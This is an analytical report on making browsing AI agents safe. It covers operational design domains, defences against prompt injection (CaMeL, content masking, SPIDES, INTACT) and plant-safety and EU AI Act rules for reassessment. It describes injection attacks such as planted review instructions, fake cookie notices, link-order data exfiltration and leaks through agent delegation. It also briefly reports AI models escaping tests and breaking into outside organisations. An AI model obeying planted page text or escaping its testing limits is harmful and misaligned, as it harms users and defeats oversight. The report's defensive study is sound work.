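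California's 50,000 test miles are far too few to support a claim about serious crashes. If a company had no serious crashes in that distance, the upper limit on its rate would still be 60 per million miles. Human drivers where Waymo operates have about 0.21 per million miles, so the state also needs the rest of the safety case.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The published figures imply about 3 such crashes, compared with an expected 58. Three cities had no such crashes, so the 3/n rule applies directly there, with each mile as a trial.

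| City | Driverless miles | Upper limit, serious crashes per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo reports a 100% reduction in all three cities, but the evidence is strong only in Los Angeles. In Austin it is borderline, and a stricter two-sided interval would raise the limit to about 0.175. In Atlanta it is weak, because average human drivers would have about a 15% chance of covering the same distance without a serious crash.

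The human benchmark excludes freeways, so the figures mainly describe driving on other roads and don't contradict the DMV's decision. Waymo also adjusts the benchmark to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since some streets are more dangerous than others. This adjustment is the weighting by shares in the harm formula, and it works because a street's crash risk changes slowly.

Nearly all of the 271.3 million miles came before the software update of June 2026. They are still useful evidence if the update changed little else, but a safety case needs an argument that this is so. The same problem arises each time a browsing agent's developer replaces the model.

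The trials also have to be independent. If the seven cars on 18 May all met the same gap in the same cones, they provide little more evidence than one car would. Thousands of agents running the same model and reading the same page are even more alike.

The limit applies only to the conditions sampled. Suppose an agent completes 3,000 shopping trips without a failure and reads ten random pages on each. At the rate that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl, there is only about a one-in-five chance that at least one of those 30,000 pages contained a planted instruction. If three trips did encounter one and the agent ignored it each time, the exact 95% upper limit on its failure rate on such pages would still be 63%. To claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 on hostile pages, the developer needs 3,000 independent trials on hostile pages without a failure, and even those provide little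 evidence about an attacker who keeps trying new wording.

### Proposals to write domains for AI agents

Several researchers want to apply these methods to AI systems in general. Khlaaf criticizes most audits of algorithms for examining a system's general properties and ignoring the conditions in which people will use it. Her proposed domain for AI adds categories that a road domain doesn't need, such as the field of application and the different people who use or oversee the system.

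*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) uses the certified domain as a live check on an agent. A monitor estimates the current state of the world and the probability that this state lies outside the domain. That probability sets the safety margins, and a gate then gives a fixed yes or no so that auditors can retrace the decision. Every guarantee that depends on the domain lapses outside it. The domain can also include permission. For example, a hospital may ban a robot from a corridor at certain hours even if the robot could get through.

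A monitor's estimate is harder to make reliable for a browsing agent than for a robot in a corridor. The robot's sensors measure walls and people, but much of the evidence about whether a web page is safe comes from the page itself, which an attacker may have written.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* raises the broader objection that safety cases in aviation and nuclear power rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, and that modern AI systems have none of these. It proposes new safety case templates that combine different types of claim with evidence such as experiments and data from use. Filling in a template can remind a developer to state the system's boundary, but it won't show them how the system fails.

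Narrowing the agent's job answers part of the objection. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes domain-specific agents, which support a limited range of tasks, from general-purpose ones such as Claude Code, which can edit files, run commands and use the internet. A developer can realistically list what a shopping agent needs to do, but nobody could write such a list for an agent that does whatever its user asks.

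### A draft domain for a shopping agent

| Part | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Sites | Twenty named shops, each recognised by its exact web address |
| Pages | Search results, product pages with reviews, the basket and the checkout |
| Permitted actions | Search, filter, open a product and change the basket; pay once per task, up to £100, after the user has approved the order |
| Forbidden actions | Send a message, change the delivery address, add a payment card or open a link to another site |
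| Signs of leaving the domain | An unlisted address; an unfamiliar type of page; a request for a password; a total that differs from the approved one; two actions in a row with no effect; text that seems to address an AI system |
| Response | Stop before paying, leave the basket as it is and tell the user why |

Ordinary software can check most of these rules without the model. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) shows how to write a domain in a machine-readable configuration language. Its example is a vehicle, but the method is intended for other systems too. A browser could load the shopping domain in this form and compare every address and action with it. Only the last sign, text that seems to address an AI system, needs a judgement about meaning.

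Stopping is usually safer for a browsing agent than for a car. Waymos that stopped in San Francisco blocked traffic, whereas an agent that stops before paying inconveniences only the user, who may miss a sale. Stopping is riskiest just after payment, because if the agent hasn't seen the confirmation, the user may place the same order again.

Redesigns would cause many of the stops. If a shop moves product details into a new kind of page, the software may not recognise the page. The developer would then have to update the software's description of the shop, much as Waymo updates its maps. This is practical for twenty shops but hardly for the whole web.

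### A hostile review on an approved site

Suppose a user asks this agent for a particular kettle. The product page is on an approved shop's site and has forty reviews. One reviewer falsely claims that the manufacturer has recalled the kettle for overheating, and recommends a £38 replacement from another seller on the same site.

The address is on the list, the page type and the change to the basket are both permitted, and the price is below the limit. The review is written for shoppers, so even a perfect detector for text aimed at AI systems would not flag it. The agent puts the wrong kettle in the basket while staying within its operating domain.

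The approval step gives the user a chance to notice the different kettle, but it may not be enough. If the user asks why it changed, the agent repeats the story about the recall. The domain limits the user's loss to at most £100, and a kettle still arrives at the right address. If the review had instead contained an instruction to send the user's card number to another website, the browser would have blocked the action, however convincing the text.

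A developer could add "no misleading reviews" to the domain, but the agent can't check that condition, just as a Waymo can't avoid a closed lane it doesn't recognise. Excluding all reviews would be the equivalent of Waymo leaving the freeways, and software can usually identify reviews from their place on the page. But this would make the agent worse at shopping, and it would still read product descriptions written by marketplace sellers.

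### Where roads and web pages differ

The domain, the search for unknown hazards and the indicators all transfer to a browsing agent, at least in form. The statistical argument transfers less well because it depends on hazards not responding to the system. Floods occur regardless of gaps in Waymo's software, but a person who finds wording that fools a shopping agent can put it where the agent will read it.

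ISO's standard excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse of a system. California fills part of this gap by requiring cybersecurity evidence in the same safety case. However, its rules refer to cyber-attacks, intrusions and false control commands. The kettle review is none of these, because the reviewer posts it through the shop's ordinary form and the agent reads it as it should.

An attack is also much easier to copy online. A prankster would need a van, many cones and several nights to put false cones on a thousand roads, but a script can post the same review on a thousand product pages in a morning, no matter how many clean trials the developer has recorded.

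Finally, the text of a page can act as an instruction to the agent. Cars also take instructions from their surroundings and sometimes fail to follow them. Rivers reports that the second of Waymo's November recalls concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. But traffic law restricts who may direct a car, and signs and hand signals can call for only a few manoeuvres. Anyone can write to a browsing agent in ordinary language and ask for anything its tools can do. The draft domain's limits on those tools contain the card-number attack, but its list of approved sites does not stop the false recall.

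## Designs that limit what any page can make an agent do

A developer can build a whole agent around limits like the one that blocks the card-number attack on the shopping agent. The argument that the agent is safe then depends less on the model's judgement and more on what the model is able to do, because the limits prevent any page from triggering certain actions.

Once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger any consequential action, according to a paper on design patterns that Willison quotes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. Filters that look for planted instructions don't meet this standard. Their makers often advertise that the filters catch 95% of attacks, which Willison calls a failing grade in web security.

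### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), follows the principle by splitting the agent into two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task in a restricted form of Python. A second model reads web pages, emails and other untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the plan, calls the tools and stores the second model's answers in variables. The planning model never sees those answers.

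Each stored value has a label that records where it came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that allows or denies the call after checking it and the labels of its inputs.

Suppose a user asks for a table for two on Friday at Rosa's, an invented restaurant that takes bookings by email. The user wants 7 pm, or 8 pm if 7 is full, and wants the restaurant to have their phone number.

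| Step in the plan | What happens | What text on the page can change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open Rosa's page | The interpreter stores the text | The stored text |
| 2. Is 7 pm on Friday free? | The reading model answers yes or no | The answer |
| 3. Choose 7 pm if yes, 8 pm if no | The interpreter picks the time | Which of the two times it picks |
| 4. Find the address for bookings | The reading model returns one email address | The address |
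| 5. Send the request with the user's phone number | The interpreter checks the labels, then sends the email or asks the user | Nothing more |

Suppose a review on the page contains a hidden instruction for AI agents to forward the user's latest emails to a stranger. The reading model may well try to follow it, but it has no email tool and can only return a yes or no and an address. The plan contains no step that opens the inbox, and nothing on the page can add one.

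A cleverer attacker makes the reading model return the attacker's own address in step 4. The plan then runs as written but sends the email to the wrong recipient. Separating the two models doesn't prevent this, which is why CaMeL also needs labels. The phone number's label allows only the user to read it, and the recipient's address came from a web page, so the policy stops the email and the software asks the user whether to send it. The user gets the same question even when the address is genuine, because the label records only where the address came from.

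The attacker can also make the reading model answer "no" in step 2. The agent then books 8 pm even though a table was free at 7. This doesn't break any policy, because the user allowed both times.

### What the protection costs

The usual test for CaMeL is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, Slack, banking and travel. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces CaMeL's published results for two models, and *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun with an adapted version.

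| Test of CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Published, o4-mini-high | 1 of 963 | 62.5% to 81.4%, depending on the area |
| Published, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 963 | 48.6% to 53.8% in three areas, 1.4% in travel |
| SecureClaw's rerun | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (29.9%) |

SecureClaw's own design lets the agent choose each step after seeing the result of the previous one. With this design, the agent completed 59 of the 97 tasks, but not every attack was blocked.

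CaMeL reduces the number of tasks agents complete, but less so with more capable models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran teams of agents on 112 professional tasks, with and without CaMeL. The protected teams completed 21.6 percentage points fewer tasks on average across five models, but only 13.4 points fewer with the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. To get reasonable results, the researchers had to document the format of every tool's output, because the planning model writes code to process that output before seeing any of it. On the web, a site redesign could suddenly make such documentation wrong.

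Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off CaMeL's policies, which can greatly affect the results. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with and without them. Without policies, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. With policies, CaMeL blocked every attack, but its usefulness collapsed.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent delegates to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of some job applicants on Slack. One helper agent fetched the records from a database and another sent messages, and all three ran CaMeL. An instruction planted in the database passed safely through the first two agents as data. The coordinator then pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, whose planning model treats requests as trusted. The messaging agent sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to the attacker.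 The researchers propose giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, and having the interpreter reject any instruction that contains a tool's output. With this change, none of the benchmark's attacks succeeded.

Nikolaou and colleagues add a check on the plan before the agent opens anything. Their software diagrams every route the plan could take and tests whether each one follows rules that cover the whole run, such as making no payment before the user has approved. It treats loops cautiously, so it may reject some safe plans.

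### Moving the idea to web pages

AgentDojo's tools have fixed inputs and outputs, while a browsing agent has to deal with whatever appears on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) therefore had the planning model write fallbacks in advance. The average plan had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo.

The paper reports that this design keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance, based on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection. The protected version completed 62 of them when given five attempts at each, but only 31 (28%) on the first attempt. The 28% figure is more relevant to a user who wants one booking, because the first attempt needs to work. However, the unprotected agent would probably not have repeated all of its successes either.

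Foerster and colleagues also showed that a page can steer an agent along branches the plan already contains. Nearly every plan includes a step that looks for a cookie notice and closes it, so they drew a fake notice inside an advert. The agent clicked it and landed on the attacker's site. They tried two defences, comparing the picture with the page's code and asking a second model, but neither reliably stopped such attacks.

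Another approach is to show the agent only the safe parts of a page. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) replace everything the site owner cannot vouch for, such as reviews and adverts, with placeholders. The agent can ask a separate model about the hidden text, but the answer must be a yes or no, a number, a date or an item from a fixed list, so it cannot contain an instruction. They tested this on 100 tasks across ten purpose-built websites, and half the tasks needed hidden text. Agents completed about as many tasks as they did unprotected, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost.

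A wrong number can still do harm, so Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, also control where data may go and which actions untrusted text may influence. They tested their system on 28 linked websites against an unusually strong attacker, who could dictate the output of any model that had read the attacker's text. None of the 56 attacks succeeded against SPIDES, while 4.6% to 6.8% succeeded against content masking, because false answers could still affect the next click. SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model. It asked for approval an average of 1.84 times per completed task, and the researchers assumed that the user would always recognise an unsafe request.

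Both systems depend on site owners to label content correctly. In SPIDES, anything unlabelled on a trusted site counts as trusted, so an owner who forgets to label the reviews exposes the agent to all of them. Nikolić and colleagues had a model infer the labels from the structure of the page, with the text removed. It missed none of the groups of untrusted elements on Reddit, about 7% on Booking.com and about 10% on GitLab.

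### INTACT: one element at a time

*What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) presents INTACT, which needs no labels from site owners. It relies on facts the browser can establish without reading the text, such as whether an element is a heading or a button. It also records which script created or changed each element, because adverts, chat windows and other outside services often write directly into a shop's page, and the browser then treats what they write as the shop's own.

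The browser's usual method missed 58.7% of third-party elements on 1,270 real landing pages that Iqbal captured in September 2026. This is a problem for Chrome's agent, which hides frames that come from sites unrelated to the task but still reads anything a third-party script has written into the main page.

INTACT shows the model one element at a time, together with the user's request and a log of earlier steps that contains no text from other elements. The model decides whether the task needs this element and, if so, whether to click it, type in it or select an option. Software outside the model applies the decision to that element only, rejects any action the element doesn't support, and asks the user before acting on anything from a third party.

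In one of Iqbal's examples, a user wants to open Insurer A's quote on a comparison site that contains a planted note with instructions for AI assistants to open Insurer B's. An ordinary agent opened B's. INTACT's model also read the note, but while reading it, the model could act only on the note itself, which had nothing to click. By the time the model reached the links, the note was no longer in its context.

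Iqbal then added one attack each to 1,091 of the captured pages and told the model to obey planted instructions, which simulates an agent that an attacker has fully persuaded. The table compares INTACT with an ordinary planner that reads the whole page at once. An attack counts as successful if it gets a step into the plan.

| What the planted text asks for | Attacks | Ordinary planner | INTACT |
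|---|---|---|---|
| An action on another element | 545 | 404 (74%) | 8 (1.5%) |
| Page data typed into the attacker's own form | 546 | 393 (72%) | 132 (24%) |
| Total | 1,091 | 797 (73.1%) | 140 (12.8%) |

The totals are not directly comparable, because the ordinary planner would carry out its 797 attacks, while INTACT's 140 would at most produce a request for the user's consent. The second row also overstates INTACT's failures, because in most of those 132 cases the model proposed clicking the attacker's "Continue" button, which looks like the next step of a form. It never copied the data the attacker wanted, whereas the ordinary planner did so in 345 of 546 cases.

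INTACT would also have prompted the user for consent in 112 of the 1,091 tasks when there was no attack. In 58 of these, the third party was a cookie-consent service, and in 22 it was another domain belonging to the same site. A user who mostly sees harmless requests may approve a harmful one out of habit.

Iqbal's experiment covers plans for single pages. No agent carried out a step, and attacks that span several pages are out of scope. Iqbal also assumes that the site is honest and trusts everything its server delivers, which would include customer reviews that a shop stores. The false kettle recall would probably fail against INTACT anyway, but only because the model cannot use what it reads in a review to choose a product, so honest reviews would have no effect either. For the same reason, INTACT cannot compare the fares on a page to find the cheapest train to York, though it could use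 a "cheapest first" button.

Iqbal reports a 3.7% loss of functionality, measured as the share of tasks where a judging model found only the ordinary plan suitable. The judge could assess both plans for only 611 tasks, and the 40 losses are 6.5% of those. The same model wrote and judged the plans. Planning took a median of 83 seconds, compared with 2.5 for the ordinary planner, although Iqbal estimates that running calls in parallel would cut this to about 12.

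### Simpler limits in products

Most users will meet simpler limits before they meet CaMeL or INTACT. The four in the table can work with any model.

| Limit | What it stops | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of approved sites | Visits to unknown sites | Access to most of the web | A stranger posts on an approved site, or an approved site redirects elsewhere |
| Automatic opening only of addresses already in a public index | Private data hidden in a new web address | Warnings for new or personal links | The address is public but the page is false or hostile |
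| Browsing while logged out | Actions in the user's accounts | Orders, messages and saved details | The user's request itself contains private data |
| Confirmation before payment | Silent purchases | An interruption for each purchase | The software misses the payment, or the user approves without checking |

OpenAI uses the second limit in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that opening a web address also sends that address to the site. An attacker can therefore get an agent to add a private detail to a link, and then read that detail in the site's records. A list of approved sites is a weak defence, because many legitimate sites have links that forward visitors to other sites. OpenAI instead checks whether an independent crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already seen the exact address. If it hasn't, the agent looks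 for another source or the user gets a warning.

OpenAI claims only that this prevents the agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address itself. Even this claim needs qualification, because the order in which an agent opens links can also reveal information. In principle, an attacker could publish ten pages, one for each digit, and wait for the crawler to record them. An agent could then reveal a six-digit login code by opening the pages that match its digits in order, even though every address had passed the check. Preventing this would require another rule, such as a limit on how many links the agent may open automatically.

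Browsing while logged out is the bluntest of the four limits but the easiest to reason about, because an agent cannot misuse an account it has no access to. SPIDES similarly treats a click as consequential only on sites where the user might have an account. However, a logged-out agent can still enter anything the user has told it into a malicious form.

A confirmation prompt protects the user only if it reliably appears. Iqbal cites a test in which researchers asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart shop. In some runs, Comet filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking for confirmation. If the model decides when to ask, a page can influence that decision, so software outside the model has to recognise the payment and hold it until the user confirms.

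An agent can also ask for approval too often. OpenAI warns that frequent alerts can train people to click through them, and TechSpot raised frequent requests as a drawback of CaMeL. At SPIDES's average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, someone whose agent completes ten tasks a day would face about 18 requests. A confirmation reserved for payments would appear far less often and have a better chance of getting the user's attention.

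### What holds whatever a page contains

Let u be the user's request, w everything the agent reads on the web, and P(u) the set of actions that the plan and the policies permit for that request. A design like CaMeL aims to guarantee that:

**for every w, the agent's actions stay within P(u)**

For harms that require an action outside P(u), such as forwarding the user's inbox to a stranger, hₖ is zero on every kind of page. The harm formula's total for these harms is therefore zero however the mix of pages changes, and a developer can claim this without knowing what is on the web.

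The claim that a design limits what any page can make an agent do is weaker when the permitted actions depend on the page. A design that trusts some parts of a page is more useful than one that trusts none, but it again relies on assumptions about other people's websites.

| Design | What text on a page cannot do | What the guarantee assumes |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Add a step to the plan, or send a value where its label forbids | The interpreter and policies are correct, and no agent passes page text to another as an instruction |
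| Content masking | Put free text in front of the model that acts | The site is honest and labels every untrusted element |
| SPIDES | Without approval, trigger actions in the user's accounts or send private data to sites not cleared to receive it | The labels and the user's list of trusted sites are correct |
| INTACT | Direct an action on another element, or act on third-party content without approval | The site is honest, and its scripts do not tamper with the record of who wrote what |

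All of these designs still allow harm through permitted actions. The simplest case is false information, as when Rosa's page wrongly shows Friday at 7 as full. An agent cannot use labels to detect an error on a restaurant's own page.

Biased choices can be harder to notice. If a user asks for the best-reviewed headphones under £100, the agent may buy any of twenty pairs, and a seller only has to make one of them look best. Nikolić and colleagues limit this bias by having the separate model read each review with no memory of the others, so one planted review cannot change how it reads the rest. The seller then needs to control a substantial share of the reviews. But if the agent is looking for one particular item, a single dishonest listing can make the model misidentify it. The researchers suggest checking all the candidates and treating several matches as a sign of tampering.

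Planning before reading any web pages can make an agent's outdated beliefs more harmful. CaMeL's planning model writes its plan from the user's request and what it learned in training. If its plan for the hotel booking in Caracas had no step to check the news, a headline about the raid, even on the hotel's own page, could not add one.

Some tasks cannot be planned in advance because the user wants the agent to do whatever a page or document says. In one example from *The LLMbda Calculus*, the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that looked up each instruction in the file and ran the matching tool. The program did what the user asked, but it let the file's author control every tool, and attacks succeeded when the policies were off. Four independently built systems fail on much the same cases, which suggests a limit of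 the whole approach. When the user lets a page decide what the agent does, separating instructions from data cannot show which of the page's instructions the user would have wanted.

### Whether the limits make agents useless

People use browsing agents largely because an agent can read something unexpected and change course. Critics can argue that forbidding this removes the main reason to have an agent, since an ordinary script can also follow a fixed plan. They can point to SecureClaw's rerun, in which CaMeL completed 29 of 97 tasks.

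The best defense of these limits is that many tasks need less freedom than they seem to. Foerster and colleagues found that a planner could often predict what the screen would show without seeing it. With two of its five models, SPIDES completed more tasks than an unprotected agent. With Claude Opus 5.5, this was partly because SPIDES hid passwords and similar material from the main model, which avoided some refusals. But researchers wrote or generated the tasks in all these tests, so nobody yet knows what share of real users' requests agents could complete under such limits.

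The best models now resist planted text so well that the protection may also seem unnecessary. In the experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 withstood all 949 attacks without CaMeL, though they caution that stronger, adaptive attacks might still succeed. Losing 13 points of task completion to guard against attacks that may never come is hard to justify unless a single successful attack could do serious harm, such as emptying a bank account.

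A developer can set different limits for different parts of a task. An agent that is logged out, holds no private data and cannot send or buy anything can read the open web freely, because a hostile page can do little more than mislead it. When the user wants to act on what it found, a second, tightly limited agent can take over. The first agent should pass on only data, such as a product's web address and price, because an instruction it wrote could carry an attacker's text into the second. The user still has to check that the first agent chose the right product.

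## What should trigger a new check when only the web has changed: plant safety rules and AI law

Even a tightly limited agent can do harm through the actions its developer permits, and how often it does depends on web pages that keep changing. A developer who has argued that an agent is safe therefore needs a rule for when to recheck that argument. Chemical plants have had such rules for decades, because a plant can become more dangerous when its owner installs a new reactor or when someone builds a fuel depot next door.

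### Changes the plant makes itself

The US rule, set out in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, covers sites that hold dangerous chemicals above certain quantities, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine. It requires employers to have written procedures for managing any change to the chemicals, technology, equipment or working methods they use in a hazardous process, and any change elsewhere on the site that could affect that process. Before making a change, the employer must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, the time it needs, any new operating procedures and who has to authorise it. The employer must also train workers whose jobs will change before the process restarts.

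The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification. A plant can swap a worn valve for another that meets the same specification without a review, but it needs a review if it raises the pressure in the pipe.

Most of this applies to a browsing agent. A new model is clearly a change, and so is a new permission to make payments. A developer should also review a new search tool, even if it looks like a replacement in kind, because Chen and colleagues found that switching search tools changed GPT-5's accuracy by 14 points.

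The fuel depot next door does not trigger a review under this procedure, because the employer itself has changed nothing. The employer also cannot carry out a review "prior to any change" if it learns of the change only when the tanks arrive. The developer of a browsing agent is in the same position when a shop redesigns its checkout.

### Changes outside the fence

US plants deal with the depot mainly through revalidation. Each plant must have a process hazard analysis, a study of what could go wrong and how the plant would prevent it. At least every five years, a team must update and revalidate this study so that it is "consistent with the current process". This requirement doesn't mention the plant's neighbours. However, a non-mandatory appendix to the rule includes "external factors that might impact the process" in the scope of a hazard analysis, so a careful team would include the depot,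 though it might do so almost five years late.

Britain's rules deal with outside changes more directly. *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (COMAH) require operators of the most hazardous sites to keep a safety report and to review it in any of the cases below. The right-hand column gives a suggested equivalent of each case for a browsing agent.

| When a plant must review its safety report | Possible counterpart for a browsing agent |
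|---|---|
| No later than five years after the operator last sent it to the regulator | The safety case reaches its expiry date |
| After a major accident at the site | The agent sends a user's savings to a stranger |
| When "new facts" or new technical knowledge about safety justify it, including lessons from accidents and near misses | A security company publishes a new kind of attack |
| When people learn more about how to assess hazards | A better test exposes failures that the old one missed |
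| Before a modification that could significantly affect major hazards | The developer plans to add a payment tool |
| After a change to the safety management system that could have the same effect | The developer relaxes its rules on user approval |

The "new facts" trigger is the most useful one for the web because it does not depend on who caused the change. But it relies on the operator to learn of the new fact and judge whether it justifies a review. The regulations partly make up for this by requiring an operator that reviews the report and decides to change nothing to tell the regulator so in writing without delay, which leaves a record of the review.

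*The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (COMAH) also require the regulator to provide some of the information. It must identify "domino groups", which are sites where an accident could be more likely or more serious because of their location or what their neighbours store. If it has information about a site's immediate surroundings that the operators did not provide, such as a risky development nearby, it must pass this on to every operator in the group. The operators must then exchange information with each other and tell neighbouring sites not covered by the regulations that they are close to such a group.

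When LayerX found a game that made six AI browsers leak login details, no regulator warned the companies. LayerX contacted them itself, and three never replied. A regulator with COMAH's duties would have had to warn every company whose agent might be vulnerable to the same attack. The comparison fails for neighbours, though, because a plant has only a handful, all with postal addresses, while an agent may read any of millions of websites whose owners don't know it exists.

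The five-year limit is also far too long for the web. If a hazard appears at a random time, the next scheduled review is on average half an interval away, which is two and a half years under a five-year rule and about two weeks under a monthly one. If malicious planted instructions kept growing at the 32% in three months that Google measured, there would be more than 250 times as many after five years. Few browsing agents will stay in service that long, so most would never get a scheduled review under a five-year rule.

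### What the EU's AI Act counts as a change

The European Union's AI Act puts its most detailed duties on "high-risk" systems. An ordinary shopping agent is unlikely to be one, but an agent that reads job applicants' websites and ranks the applicants for an employer would be, because the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. Suppose such an agent has passed its checks and nobody alters it, but applicants then start hiding a new kind of praise for themselves on their home pages.

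The Act requires a conformity assessment (a check against its requirements) before sale and another after a "substantial modification". The text adopted in 2024 defines such a modification as a change to the AI system after release that the original assessment did not plan for, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. New text on applicants' websites does not change the system, even if it alters the rankings. The company that sells the agent therefore needs no new assessment, just as the US plant needs no management-of-change review for the depot.

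Article 15 of the Act covers more of the problem, because it requires a high-risk system to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in its environment, and to resist unauthorised third parties who try to alter its output by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Hidden praise fits the second requirement well. If the new wording fools the agent, the agent may no longer meet the Act's requirements, even though nobody has modified it. The requirement is harder to apply to an applicant who openly lies about a degree, because a lie that would also fool a human recruiter doesn't exploit a weakness particular to the software.

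Article 72 of the Act, on post-market monitoring, is the provision most likely to apply when only the web has changed. The provider must systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life to judge whether it still complies. A provider with reason to think the system no longer complies must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. A change in the web therefore leads to corrective action under the Act only if monitoring detects its effect on the system. The article sets no monitoring interval or number of test runs, and it does not specifically require tests on live pages.

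Most of these duties also won't apply for some time. The AI Omnibus, the amending law, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Lawmakers moved the dates partly because the technical standards were late, according to the recitals of the Official Journal of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The high-risk dates in the table come from Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

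| Who has the duties | When they apply |
|---|---|
| Providers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic | Since 2025, with enforcement by the Commission since 2 August 2026 |
| Providers of stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the recruitment agent | From 2 December 2027 |
| Providers of high-risk systems built into other products | From 2 August 2028 |

Monitoring may be an exception. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high risk AI systems* lists the monitoring and incident-reporting duties as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in one group of regulated products. The recruitment agent is not in that group.

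### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The makers of the models inside browsing agents also have duties. Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning very large ones such as loss of control over a model. The European Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that this duty runs "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. On that reading, a provider must keep assessing a model after release, including how changes on the web since then affect its risks.

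The general-purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, turns this into triggers. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, and Soares reports that signatories commit to reassessing risks after serious incidents. The Code's safety chapter, published in July 2025, also requires a report on each model's risks, which the company must update when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting those risks no longer holds. The chapter's examples include a material change in how people use the model, a serious incident with a similar model, and developments that undermine the "external validity" of earlier tests, meaning how well their results carry over to real use.

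That last example is close to COMAH's "new facts", and a change in the web could certainly qualify. If a company tested its model against the attacks in use in June and a much stronger kind spread in September, the June results would be weak evidence of how well the model would resist attacks in October.

The scheduled updates are weaker. For a company's most capable models, the Code asks for an updated report at least every six months, but waives this if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. An unchanged model may therefore qualify for the waiver even if the web around it has changed completely. The duty to update after new developments still applies, but it depends on the company noticing them.

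The Code also covers only systemic risks, so no one has to update a model report when a false review makes an agent buy the wrong kettle, even if this happens to ten thousand people. The rules for high-risk systems don't cover a shopping agent either, so its typical harms fall outside both.

Liability law may fill part of this gap. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It can make a manufacturer liable if software is unsafe because it lacks an update the manufacturer could have supplied. A developer that ignored a well-known attack might have to compensate a consumer if the attack then made its agent delete their files. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial loss, so it would not cover money lost because an agent bought the wrong kettle.

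In January 2026, the US federal standards institute NIST asked for public comments on how to secure AI agents, including against planted instructions. NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies, so even if it recommended retesting when attacks change, companies would not be legally required to retest unless a contract or law adopted the recommendation.

### Whether tests before release count

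The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations during such tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but could once an escaped model affected the EU market.

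Scannell's reading fits the structure of the Act, which regulates products and attaches most duties to their sale or first use. But the Act's purpose favors the Commission's reading, because a hacked company suffers the same damage whether or not the model was on sale. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume that a model they never release is out of scope. The question is still unsettled, and Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment even though they happened during internal research.

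*EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* points out that the Act's research exemption does not cover "testing in real-world conditions", which means temporary testing outside the laboratory and has its own procedures. Lawmakers probably had trials with human participants in mind, and it is unclear whether a shopping agent's trial run on real shops counts. If it does, a developer that tests on live pages has more legal duties than one that tests only on a frozen copy, although only the live test can reveal that the web has changed. A developer that has already suspended live tests, as Anthropic has, would then have one more reason not to resume them.

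### A monitoring scheme

The law leaves companies to design the monitoring. A workable scheme needs regular measurements, like a plant's scheduled revalidation, and a list of events that trigger an immediate check, like COMAH's "new facts".

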